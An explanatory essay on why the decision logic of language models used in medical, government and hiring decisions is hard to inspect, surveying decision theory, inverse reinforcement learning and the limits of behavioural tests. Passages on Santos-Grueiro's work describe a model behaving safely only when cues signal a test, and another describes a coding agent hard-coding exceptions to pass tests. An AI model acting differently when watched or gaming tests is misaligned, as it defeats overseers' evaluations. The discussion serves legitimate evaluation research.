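# Why the reasoning behind AI models' high-stakes choices is hard to inspect, and what behavioural tests can show

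## What decision logic means and why it is hard to see

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it can answer a question by continuing it with an answer. Patients, companies and government offices now use these models for choices with serious consequences, such as whether to renew a prescription or which grants to cancel. A model's decision logic is whatever leads it from the facts of a case to one choice rather than another. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, a study of models' medical decisions, notes that models are moving into high-stakes work "yet their decision logic remains difficult to interpret".

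A clinic might give a model the notes on a 58-year-old man who has had chest tightness for two days and came in because his wife insisted. It asks the model for one of three answers: "refer" (send him to the emergency department), "do not refer", or "defer" (leave the decision to a doctor). If the model answers "refer", why did it choose that answer?

### From the notes to the answer

The software first cuts the notes into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so that "tightness" comes to carry something of "chest" and "two days", and transforms the result using the model's parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. The intermediate numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. At the top of the stack the model computes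 a score for every token it could write next, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i ÷ T) ÷ the sum of exp(score of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much of the probability goes to the top-scoring token. Suppose each of the clinic's three answers is a single token and no other token has a noticeable chance of being chosen. If "refer" scores 2, "do not refer" 1 and "defer" 0, then at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "refer" rises to about 87 percent. At either temperature, the software then draws one answer at random according to the probabilities.

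The 67 percent is the chance that the model writes "refer", not the chance that the man is having a heart attack. The two can differ widely. A cautious model might write "refer" nearly every time for patients whose risk it estimates at 20 percent.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The software samples this text token by token in the same way, and the model uses each new token when computing the next. Two runs on the same notes can therefore produce different reasoning and different answers. The overall chance of "refer" is an average over every reasoning text the model could write, weighted by how likely each text is. Nobody can compute that average exactly, but running the case many times gives an estimate. If 14 runs out of 20 end in "refer", the estimate is 70 percent, give or take about 10 points.

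An outsider can observe only some of these points. The clinic knows what notes it sent, but the company running the product may add its own instructions, called a system prompt, and keep them private. The activations exist only on the machine that runs the model. Researchers can record and alter the activations of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but they need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model. Services differ in whether they return token probabilities and whether they show the written reasoning in full, in summary or not at all. The answer is always visible. A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and does not examine the steps between them.

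### Three things people mean by "the reason"

A statistician with a thousand of the model's decisions might explain the referral by saying that the model refers a patient whenever the probability of an emergency it reports, when asked separately, is above 9 percent. If the clinic asked the model for its reasons, it might write that chest tightness in a man of 58 calls for urgent tests. An engineer with access to the activations might find that the words about the man's wife raised the score of "refer", and that cancelling their effect inside the model changes the answer to "defer".

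The three address different questions. The statistician has given the rule that best fits many choices, the model has given a reason, and the engineer has described part of the computation that produced this answer. A mechanistic account is a description of that computation, tested by intervening on it.

The fitted rule and the computation can come apart because different computations can give the same outputs. Imagine one model that works out something like a probability of emergency and compares it with a cut-off. Imagine another that reacts to a stock of alarming phrases, each of which pushes up both the probability it reports and the score of "refer". On a thousand ordinary cases the two might be observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs on every case tested, whatever happens inside. They would part over a healthy patient who mentions having watched a film about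 a heart attack. (Whether there is anything more to know about a model once a rule fits all its choices is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

A model's stated reasons can differ from both the rule that fits its choices and the computation that produced them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Khurram Yamin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research asked models how heavily they weighed each kind of diagnostic error, then compared the replies with the weights that best fitted the models' decisions. All the models they evaluated struggled to describe the fitted weights accurately. The models may have reported their weights badly, or they may have had no weights to report, only a pattern of choices that a set of weights happens to fit. A plausible explanation may also be unfaithful to the computation, meaning that it doesn't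 name the factors that drove the choice.

Which sense matters depends on who is asking. A fitted rule is enough for a hospital that wants to forecast next month's referrals, as long as next month's patients resemble those used to fit the rule. A lender legally required to tell an applicant why it refused a loan needs a reason that is true of that particular refusal.

### Belief, utility and expected cost

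Research on fitted rules borrows its vocabulary from decision theory, which splits a choice under uncertainty into two ingredients. A belief is a probability for each way the world might be: here, the probability p that the patient needs emergency care. A utility function is a set of numbers that say how good each outcome is for the chooser. A cost or loss function says how bad each outcome is, and is the same thing with the sign reversed. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability, and a chooser who is rational in the textbook sense takes the action with the highest expected utility. In terms of cost, the rule is to choose the action a that gives the smallest value of

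expected cost of a = the sum, over possible states θ, of P(θ | x) × C(a, θ)

where x is the evidence, P(θ | x) is the chooser's probability for state θ given that evidence, and C(a, θ) is the cost of taking action a when θ is the true state.

The clinic's question has two states and three actions, the same structure that Yamin and colleagues use for diagnosis. F is the loss from a false alarm, M is the loss from a missed emergency, and D is the loss from deferring. A correct answer has zero loss.

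| Answer | Cost if he needs emergency care | Cost if he does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0 | F | (1 − p) × F |
| Do not refer | M | 0 | p × M |
| Defer | D | D | D |

If deferral is not an option, referring is better than not referring when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, that is, when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). This threshold depends only on the ratio M ÷ F, so multiplying both F and M by a hundred doesn't change it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage, gives the example of a ratio of ten to one. A chooser who counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a needless referral should refer whenever p is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. If the needless referral is ten times as bad instead, the threshold rises to ten in eleven.

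When deferring is an option, it can be the best choice at intermediate probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed emergency and 0.5 for a deferral. If p is the probability of an emergency, "do not refer" has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 5 percent, "refer" when it is above 50 percent, and "defer" in between. If the penalty for deferring were above 10/11, deferring would never be the best choice.

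The split matters in practice because the same bad decision can have two causes that need different fixes. A model that sends a sick man home may have underestimated his risk, in which case it needs better medical judgment. Or it may have judged the risk well but given too little weight to missed emergencies, in which case it needs different instructions. Yamin and colleagues point out that evaluators who look only at the model's default behaviour cannot tell which cause is responsible. They also point out that no single cost ratio is right for everyone, because a crowded emergency department and an anxious parent may reasonably want different ones.

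A single choice does not reveal both the model's belief and the relative costs behind it. The answer "refer" fits a belief of 60 percent with equal costs as well as it fits a belief of 15 percent with a cost ratio of ten to one. Researchers therefore ask the model for its probability in a separate conversation, treat the reply as its elicited belief, and look for the costs that best account for its choices given that belief. Costs inferred this way are called revealed preferences because they are based on what the model chooses, not on what it says it prefers. The formula is a benchmark for assessing those choices, and a model can act roughly as it prescribes without computing anything like it.

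### Why the logic is hard to see

The most obvious obstacle is size. DeepSeek R1, one of the open-weight models in these studies, has 671 billion parameters. Researchers can read every one of them and still not know what they do. Training, not a programmer, set their values together to improve the model's outputs, and no parameter is labelled as representing how serious a missed emergency is. If the model does weigh one error against another, that process may be spread over many layers and mixed with the processing of grammar and medical vocabulary.

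It is easy to ask a model to explain its answer, but the same process produces both the answer and the explanation. The probabilities a model reports are also hard to trust. Yamin, Tang and colleagues warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) that a stated belief may be "simply an individual text output", unconnected with anything else the model does. They add that training a model towards preferred answers may teach it to report distorted probabilities.

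Answers also vary with wording and sampling. When Yamin and colleagues reframed a question that asked for probabilities, the ones Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave shifted much more than when the researchers repeated the original question. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, reframing changed the answers about as much as repetition did. In the triage study, the cost ratio that fitted a model's decisions changed with the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed it. A finding about a model's decision logic therefore applies to a particular prompt and settings, and may not hold for the same model in another product.

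Outsiders often cannot find out what those settings are in commercial products. One example is ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI released in early 2026. According to Yamin and colleagues, the version that earlier researchers tested is no longer publicly accessible, and its system prompt, safeguards and exact configuration remain undisclosed. The triage study had to use GPT-5-mini instead, the model that reportedly powered the service.

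The last obstacle is that there is no independent way to check the real reason behind a choice, and this would remain true even if every company published everything. A diagnosis can be checked because doctors can examine the patient, or a panel of physicians can agree on what the notes call for. Psychologists and economists have the same problem when they study people's beliefs. Nobody can observe those beliefs directly, and people's reports may change depending on how they are asked, so researchers often judge a reported belief by how well it predicts action. Yamin and colleagues apply that standard to models and acknowledge its limits. If a model passes their tests, its behaviour on the cases tested can't be distinguished from that of some roughly rational chooser who holds the reported belief. That is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving it, and a sufficiently sophisticated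 deceiver could also pass.

### Where models take part in consequential decisions

The best-documented medical case is in Utah. Since January 2026 the state has waived some rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, can use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the product as a generative AI application, which for a chatbot generally means a language model. The chatbot asks about the patient's prescriptions and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This choice is similar to the clinic's choice between acting and deferring.

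Under the pilot's design, the system works without routine review only after two stages of checks. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request about three months into the pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays later figures, which Doctronic gave to the state and which the radio station KUER published. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 had safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

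Doctronic cites 97 percent agreement with human doctors. That figure measures only outputs, and many kinds of decision logic could produce it, including some that would fail on patients unlike those seen so far. Outputs also depend on what information the system receives. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the pharmacy record, which lists the drugs a patient has collected, with a full health record. The pharmacy record does not reliably include recent laboratory results, new diagnoses or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug. A renewal that looks like poor judgment may therefore result from missing information. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists three more pilots in the state besides Doctronic's, from Legion, Nolla and August AI.

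In government, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, described using ChatGPT and keywords about diversity, equity and inclusion to cut federal grants. ABC News reports the ruling against those cuts in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). Because staff used both, we need further evidence to tell whether the keywords or the model led to a particular cancellation.

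The public record is less clear in hiring. The Baltimore Sun's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) covers a suit over AI tools from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. In its November reply, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that there was no evidence its AI had scored the applicants who joined the age-discrimination claim. The dispute shows that people can disagree over whether an AI took part in a decision at all, before anyone asks how it reasoned. It is weak evidence about language models in particular, because it concerns AI screening in general.

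Most of what researchers know about models' decision logic comes from experiments, where no one's care depends on the answer. ChatGPT Health is a real product, but its best-known test used fictional patients. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it case descriptions written by physicians, and it recommended too little urgency in more than half of the clear emergencies. The other studies by Yamin and colleagues asked general-purpose models about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They drew the heart and diabetes cases from real patient data and the two childhood problems from probability models specified by a clinician. In such experiments, researchers can repeat a case, change its wording and ask for a probability separately from the decision, which clinic records seldom allow.

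## What choices can reveal in principle

Since the 1920s, economists and philosophers have studied how much an observer can learn about a chooser's beliefs and values from choices alone. Their central results are representation theorems. Each one starts from rationality axioms, which are consistency conditions on choices, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. The theorem is that a set of choices obeys the axioms if and only if there is a utility function under which the chooser always takes an option with the highest expected utility.

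At least one utility function of the required kind fits the choices if they obey all the axioms, and none fits if they break any. When one fits, an observer who sees enough choices can work it out without asking the chooser for reasons.

### From choices to utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to each possible outcome with a stated probability. The usual list has four axioms:

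- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30 percent chance of A is better than a 30 percent chance of B, provided that the other 70 percent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

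Anyone who maximises expected utility obeys these axioms, because numbers have an order and averaging preserves that order. The harder half of the proof derives the utilities from the axioms. Continuity implies that every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse. Every lottery therefore reduces to a chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. This chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the chooser prefers the lottery where it is higher.

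The same steps can measure how bad a chooser considers each kind of error. In the clinic's referral problem, the best outcome is a correct answer, the worst is a missed emergency, and a false alarm is in between. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between a certain false alarm and a gamble that gives a correct answer 90 percent of the time and a missed emergency 10 percent of the time. If a correct answer has utility 1 and a missed emergency has utility 0, the false alarm has utility 0.9. Compared with a correct answer, a false alarm loses 0.1 and a missed emergency loses 1, so the chooser treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

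The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, gives another function that fits the choices equally well. In *Decision Theory*, a survey for philosophers, Buchak therefore warns against treating features that change with this rescaling, like the zero point, as facts about the chooser. Rescaling does not change ratios of differences in utility, such as the ten-to-one cost ratio.

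### When beliefs have to be inferred too

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem about choices in which the probabilities aren't given, such as a choice based on clinical notes that don't state how likely the patient is to be ill. The options are acts, each with a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. For instance, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. If a chooser's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, those preferences determine a unique probability for every event. They also determine a utility for every outcome, up to the rescaling just described.

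One set of choices can reveal both how strongly a person believes something and how much they value the outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how in 1926, and Buchak explains his method with a coin. Suppose someone is offered a choice between a prize if the coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If they want the prize, don't care about heads or tails as such, and are indifferent between the two offers, then their degree of belief in heads is 0.5. The observer doesn't need to know how much the prize is worth to them, because it is the same in both offers.

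An observer could measure a belief about illness in the same way, by asking the chooser to pick between winning the prize if the patient is ill and winning it if a wheel stops on a segment covering 40 percent of its rim. A chooser who prefers the wheel puts the probability of illness below 40 percent. This works only if the prize is worth the same to the chooser whether the patient is ill or well. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models, notes that standard expected utility theory rules out utilities that vary with the state of the world. If that assumption is false, the inferred probabilities can be wrong.

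Savage's theorem also requires far more choices than any experiment can collect. Andrews points out that its axioms cover the chooser's preferences in every conceivable comparison, and that some of them, such as continuity, impose no restriction when the set of options is finite. Afriat's theorem on spending and de Finetti's on stated probabilities do apply to finite data. If a model passes a test built on such a theorem, some objective fits its recorded answers. The test doesn't identify that objective, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals.

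### Acting as if

These theorems don't describe how a chooser reaches a decision. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, rational choosers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". They don't need to have the concept of expected utility.

Even Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Buchak cites an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda of an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility, but who has the same preferences as someone who does. We can build a similar agent by squaring all of an expected-utility maximiser's probabilities, so that its confidence in heads and in tails for a fair coin is 0.25 each, and then having it take the square root of each confidence before weighing the outcomes. The new agent's confidences do not add up to 1, but it makes the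 same choices as the original.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that the derived probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but says that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour treating them as such. That inference is reasonable for a person who also talks, plans and worries in ways that fit the same beliefs. It is weaker for a language model, because the model's choices could be consistent simply because it learned from text written by people, whose choices are often consistent.

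Philosophers also disagree about what a utility is. Psychological realists, as Buchak calls them, think that utility corresponds to something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Formalists think that it is only a convenient way to summarise preferences, so for them it makes no sense to ask whether a model whose choices fit a ten-to-one cost ratio really has that ratio. Realists can ask this, but they need evidence beyond the theorem to answer it.

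### Two accounts of the same referrals

With only a few kinds of choice to go on, even an observer who assumes expected-utility maximisation can be left with very different accounts. Suppose a model refers exactly those patients who have a certain sign, S. An analyst could explain its choices in either of these ways:

| | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in illness when S is present | 0.2 | 0.6 |
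| Belief in illness when S is absent | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Cost of a missed illness, relative to a false alarm | 9 | 1 |
| Refers when belief is above | 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Patients with S | Refer | Refer |
| Patients without S | Do not refer | Do not refer |
| Patient with a known probability of 0.3 | Refer | Do not refer |

In Account 1 the model rates illness as unlikely but is cautious, while in Account 2 it rates illness as likely and treats both errors as equally bad. The difference matters for improving the model. Suppose the true probability of illness is 0.2 for patients with S. Under Account 1, correcting the model's medical beliefs would not change its decisions about these patients. Under Account 2, the correction would lower its belief from 0.6 to 0.2, below its threshold, and it would stop referring them.

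More patients would not settle the matter if they only add more combinations of symptoms. The expected-cost rule is to refer a patient whenever the odds of illness, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplied by the cost ratio, exceed 1. An analyst can multiply every patient's odds by nine and divide the cost ratio by nine without changing any of these products or referrals. Account 1 then becomes a model with equal costs and beliefs of about 0.69 and 0.32. The ratio between the two expected costs also stays the same for every patient, so even a record of how close each decision was might not help.

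The last row of the table suggests how to distinguish the two accounts. The clinic could describe a patient and state that, according to a reliable test, the probability of illness is 0.3. The two accounts then predict different answers, but only if the model adopts that number. If the model instead combines the 0.3 with its own reading of the symptoms, its belief might still be above 0.5, and it could refer the patient even with the costs in Account 2. The model might also not use probabilities at all and simply react to S, so the clinic should try the case with and without S.

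A bet would also separate the accounts. If a chooser could stake a prize on either the 40 percent wheel or a patient with S having the illness, Account 1 *predicts* they would choose the wheel and Account 2 the illness. Or the researcher can ask for the probability directly, as Yamin and colleagues do. Their theorem concerns when the reported beliefs and the choices could belong to one roughly rational chooser.

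### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a program to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the agent's policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. It then tries to infer the reward function, which assigns a numerical reward to each action in each situation.

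Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central problem that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons for this. If every action earns the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Rescaling a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The situations observed may also be too few to distinguish two goals that differ in substance, as with the two accounts of the referral model. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule produces a single answer, but it relies on a preference that the researcher adds to the behavioural evidence.

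*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that an experimenter who can set the tasks can recover a chooser's reward function to any desired accuracy, apart from a constant added to every state. The method is a binary search. The chooser can stay in a state of unknown value or move to a reference state with a value of zero. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty to the first state. If the chooser stays, the unknown value plus the bonus or penalty is at least zero, and if it leaves, the sum is at most zero. Each trial halves the range of possible values, so ten trials shrink a range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002.

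Random choices can also be informative. If a chooser takes the better option 99 percent of the time in one case and 60 percent in another, the frequencies suggest how much more it values that option in each case. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study choosers whose randomness follows a known mathematical form. They show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or from behaviour under two different discount factors, which set how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. For a language model, part of the randomness comes from the temperature setting, which an operator can change without changing the model. This makes it hard to infer the strength of the model's preferences from frequencies alone.

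These positive results all depend on assumptions about the chooser. Amin and colleagues assume that it acts optimally, keeps the same underlying goals in every task, and adds the experimenter's bonus to them exactly as stated. A language model might do none of these things. Telling a model that it loses nine points for missing an illness may replace its usual weighting, shift it a little or have no effect.

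Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an agent's choices can reveal about its preferences if we don't assume it chooses optimally. They split the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, they choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function.

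Applied to the referral model, their argument gives at least three complete explanations:

- The model's reward is 1 for referring patients with S and not referring the rest, and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Its reward is the negative of that function, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- It has no preferences, and its planner always applies the same rule.

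A perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative act alike in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so more observation would not help to tell the two apart. An assistant that tries to serve goals inferred this way could fail severely. Whatever the assistant does, the observer can't rule out a goal under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

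Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second one, however perverse it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The first and third explanations contain little more than the policy itself, so they are close to the shortest possible. Turning any explanation into its negative takes two changes of sign, which add almost nothing to its length. Simplicity therefore fails to separate a goal from its opposite, and it may even favour explanations that nobody would accept. This result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that gives the true explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic accounts of human goals and biases are more complex than the degenerate ones. They support this with examples, such as the difficulty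 of specifying exactly how much an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate or wine.

It does help to add an assumption about the goals or the planner that comes from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For the referral model, an analyst might assume that the model's goals do not rank a missed illness above a correct referral. This eliminates the second explanation and seems safe, since the developer presumably trained the model to give good medical answers. But it relies on knowledge of how people built the model, and it does not help the analyst choose between Account 1 and Account 2.

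### Tests that a model might recognise

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer sees all of the behaviour. Real evaluators see a finite number of test cases, and the model may behave differently elsewhere, perhaps even because something about the tests marks them as tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses this case with a theorem. In the paper, alignment means whether a model follows the intended goals and rules, and an alignment hypothesis specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction.

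The theorem applies under three conditions. First, the evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of interactions. Second, the possible hypotheses include some under which that behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested. Third, two of the possible hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every tested interaction but different behaviour in others. No test confined to the tested interactions can then establish which of those two hypotheses is true.

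The proof compares the transcripts that each hypothesis would produce. A transcript's probability depends on how likely the tester's messages and the model's replies are, averaged over the values the signal can take during the test. The tester's messages are equally likely under both hypotheses, and by the third condition so are the model's replies. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, so any scoring rule will give the same distribution of results.

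The third condition already contains most of the conclusion, which would follow for any finite test even if the model had no signal to react to. The signal explains why a larger test may be no better. If every test case carries the same signal, ten thousand cases reveal no more than a hundred about how the model behaves without it. Santos-Grueiro requires only that something in the model's input be correlated with testing, not that the model recognise it is being tested.

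A toy example from Santos-Grueiro shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. An agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the safe bridge, but after deployment they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another has learned to follow guardrails and makes mistakes without them. A third also wants to save steps, so it takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. All three look safe during the tests, so we can't tell them apart from the test results, even though the second is merely fragile and the third has a different goal. A medical model could go wrong in the same way if every test case were a tidy summary and real notes were full of abbreviations. Santos-Grueiro also shows, using a small open-weight language model, that behaviour can depend on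 whether the prompt openly signals an evaluation.

How far can behaviour in tests and in use differ? Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from the amount of information that the model's input carries about which setting it is in, assuming that the two settings are equally likely:

largest difference in the probability of any response ≤ √(2 × information about the setting)

The information is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. If the input carries 0.005 nats of information about the setting, the probability of a referral can differ by at most 10 percentage points between testing and use. If the input completely reveals the setting, it carries about 0.69 nats, and the formula doesn't constrain the difference because its limit is above 100 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore improve a test by making it hard to distinguish from real work. The comparison has to cover the model's whole input,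 including the mix of patients and the instructions from the company that runs the product.

Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. It has no force where an evaluator has good reason to reject the third condition, for example because something fixes how the model behaves outside the tests. Tests can still find failures, and a single dangerous answer refutes the hypothesis that a model never gives one. A pass supports a narrower claim about the cases and conditions tested. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking inside the model for further evidence, but adds that connecting an internal feature to reliably good behaviour is still an open problem. (Accounts of a model's internal computation have a non-uniqueness problem of their own.)

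### Is there anything beyond the pattern?

Finite tests leave a gap that further behaviour could, in principle, fill. If two hypotheses disagree about an untested patient, one of them is wrong about that patient. But Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations agree about every possible patient. Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about which of such explanations is correct.

Eric Schwitzgebel is a leading defender of this doubt as it applies to beliefs. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though you believe it. These reactions include inner speech, emotional responses and implicit reasoning as well as outward behaviour. Belief requires no particular brain structure, such as a sentence stored in a "belief box". Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots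 "Believe"* (2025) extends the discussion to machines and argues that this view works better, both intuitively and practically, than accounts based on deep cognitive or neural architecture.

Daniel Dennett similarly argued that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He held that the pattern that makes these predictions succeed is real, even if the system has no separate internal state for each belief.

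Both views fit how people ordinarily interpret each other, which is by considering behaviour as a whole. Buchak's example is someone who brings an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50 percent, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We still think this person finds carrying an umbrella only a moderate burden, and treat the one occasion as a lapse. An analyst can similarly say that a model weighs missed illnesses heavily even though a few of its decisions don't fit. But if the analyst invents a new belief or desire to explain every exception, any behaviour will count as rational and the interpretation will be uninformative.

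*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) gives the classic argument for looking beyond patterns of behaviour. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. Two systems could behave identically, both in fact and under any other conditions, and still differ in that processing. His example is a machine that holds conversations. As Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains, a conversation of limited length can contain only a finite number of grammatical sentences, so programmers could in principle write down a sensible reply for every stage of every possible conversation. The machine would converse like an intelligent person only by looking up replies in this list.

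A look-up table for the clinic would contain every possible set of notes up to some length, each with the answer a good doctor would give. It might make perfect referrals, but it would not estimate a risk or weigh one error against another. If that is right, a utility function could fit every choice the table would ever make and still wrongly describe how the table makes them.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 2,500 possible 500-token notes, while the observable universe contains only around 10 to the power 80 atoms. Any physical system that gives good answers across so many cases has to compress them, perhaps by exploiting regularities such as the connection between chest pain and heart disease. Block can accept this, because his argument is about what intelligence is and needs the machine only to be conceivable.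 But the reply matters for language models, because it shows that good performance on a wide range of new cases is evidence against simple memorisation, though much weaker evidence about which regularities a model uses.

Other critics argue that the machine's linguistic behaviour is itself deficient. A table written for one-hour conversations has no entry for the sixty-first minute, whereas a person can keep talking. Superficialists can also reply that Schwitzgebel's dispositions include conscious experience and inner reactions, so a table without them would lack part of what belief involves, no matter what it wrote. This reply protects the theory from Block's example but makes it harder to apply to language models, since nobody knows whether they have experiences, and behavioural tests leave out much of what happens inside them.

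For someone who has to rely on a model, this dispute matters less than it seems. Even if beliefs are nothing more than patterns in actual and potential behaviour, a test samples only a tiny part of that behaviour. Knowing the mechanism can help predict the rest, so even a superficialist has a good reason to want to understand it.

### Good fit and explanation

Several papers from 2026 bring these disagreements to bear on evidence about language models. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, adopt a modest version of Schwitzgebel's approach for models' own decisions. They asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect. Using 400 basic problems, they fitted a rule of this form for each model and setting:

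log-odds of choosing A = constant + the sum, over the four attributes, of weight × (A's rating − B's rating)

The researchers then tried the rule on 100 new problems. It matched 80.4 percent of the models' choices across drugs, public policies and software, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, packaging symmetry, that attribute came out as the main driver in only 1.6 percent of cases. The choices therefore had a stable structure that carried over to new cases, which is what a superficialist would look for.

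The attribute that the models named as most important matched the most influential attribute in the fitted rule only 61 percent of the time. Freedman and Toni call the rule an operational reconstruction and do not treat it as direct access to the truth, so the mismatches could come from errors in the rule or in the models' reports. Alternative fitted rules gave broadly similar results, which makes it less likely that the mismatches come from one particular formula.

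The position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues for closer study of the decisions AI agents make as they carry out tasks through a series of actions. Two coding agents might both pass all the tests for a repaired program, even though one fixed the underlying fault and the other wrote special exceptions for the tested inputs. Their scores are identical, but their edits show the difference. In the paper's terms, a score fails to identify a property if two agents can have the same score but differ in that property. A good behavioural test adds an observation that distinguishes such agents, either by recording their intermediate steps or by changing the environment.

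This is a strong reason to collect more than final answers. It also broadens what counts as behaviour, so that some differences in how a model decides become visible without examining its internals. Other differences may not show up in any action. Cherep and colleagues regard research on models' internals as a complement to behavioural tests, with researchers using a test to find a pattern and then investigating what produces it.

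Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, gives the opposing warning, though about human decisions. Researchers increasingly use language models to predict what people will choose and to state the supposed reasons. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account matches what generated or shaped the decision. Success at the first two is not enough to establish the third. For example, a person's choices between gambles might fit sensitivity to expected value, loss aversion, limited attention, a rule of thumb or some mixture of these. A language model could predict the choices well and describe any of these causes fluently without having identified the right one.

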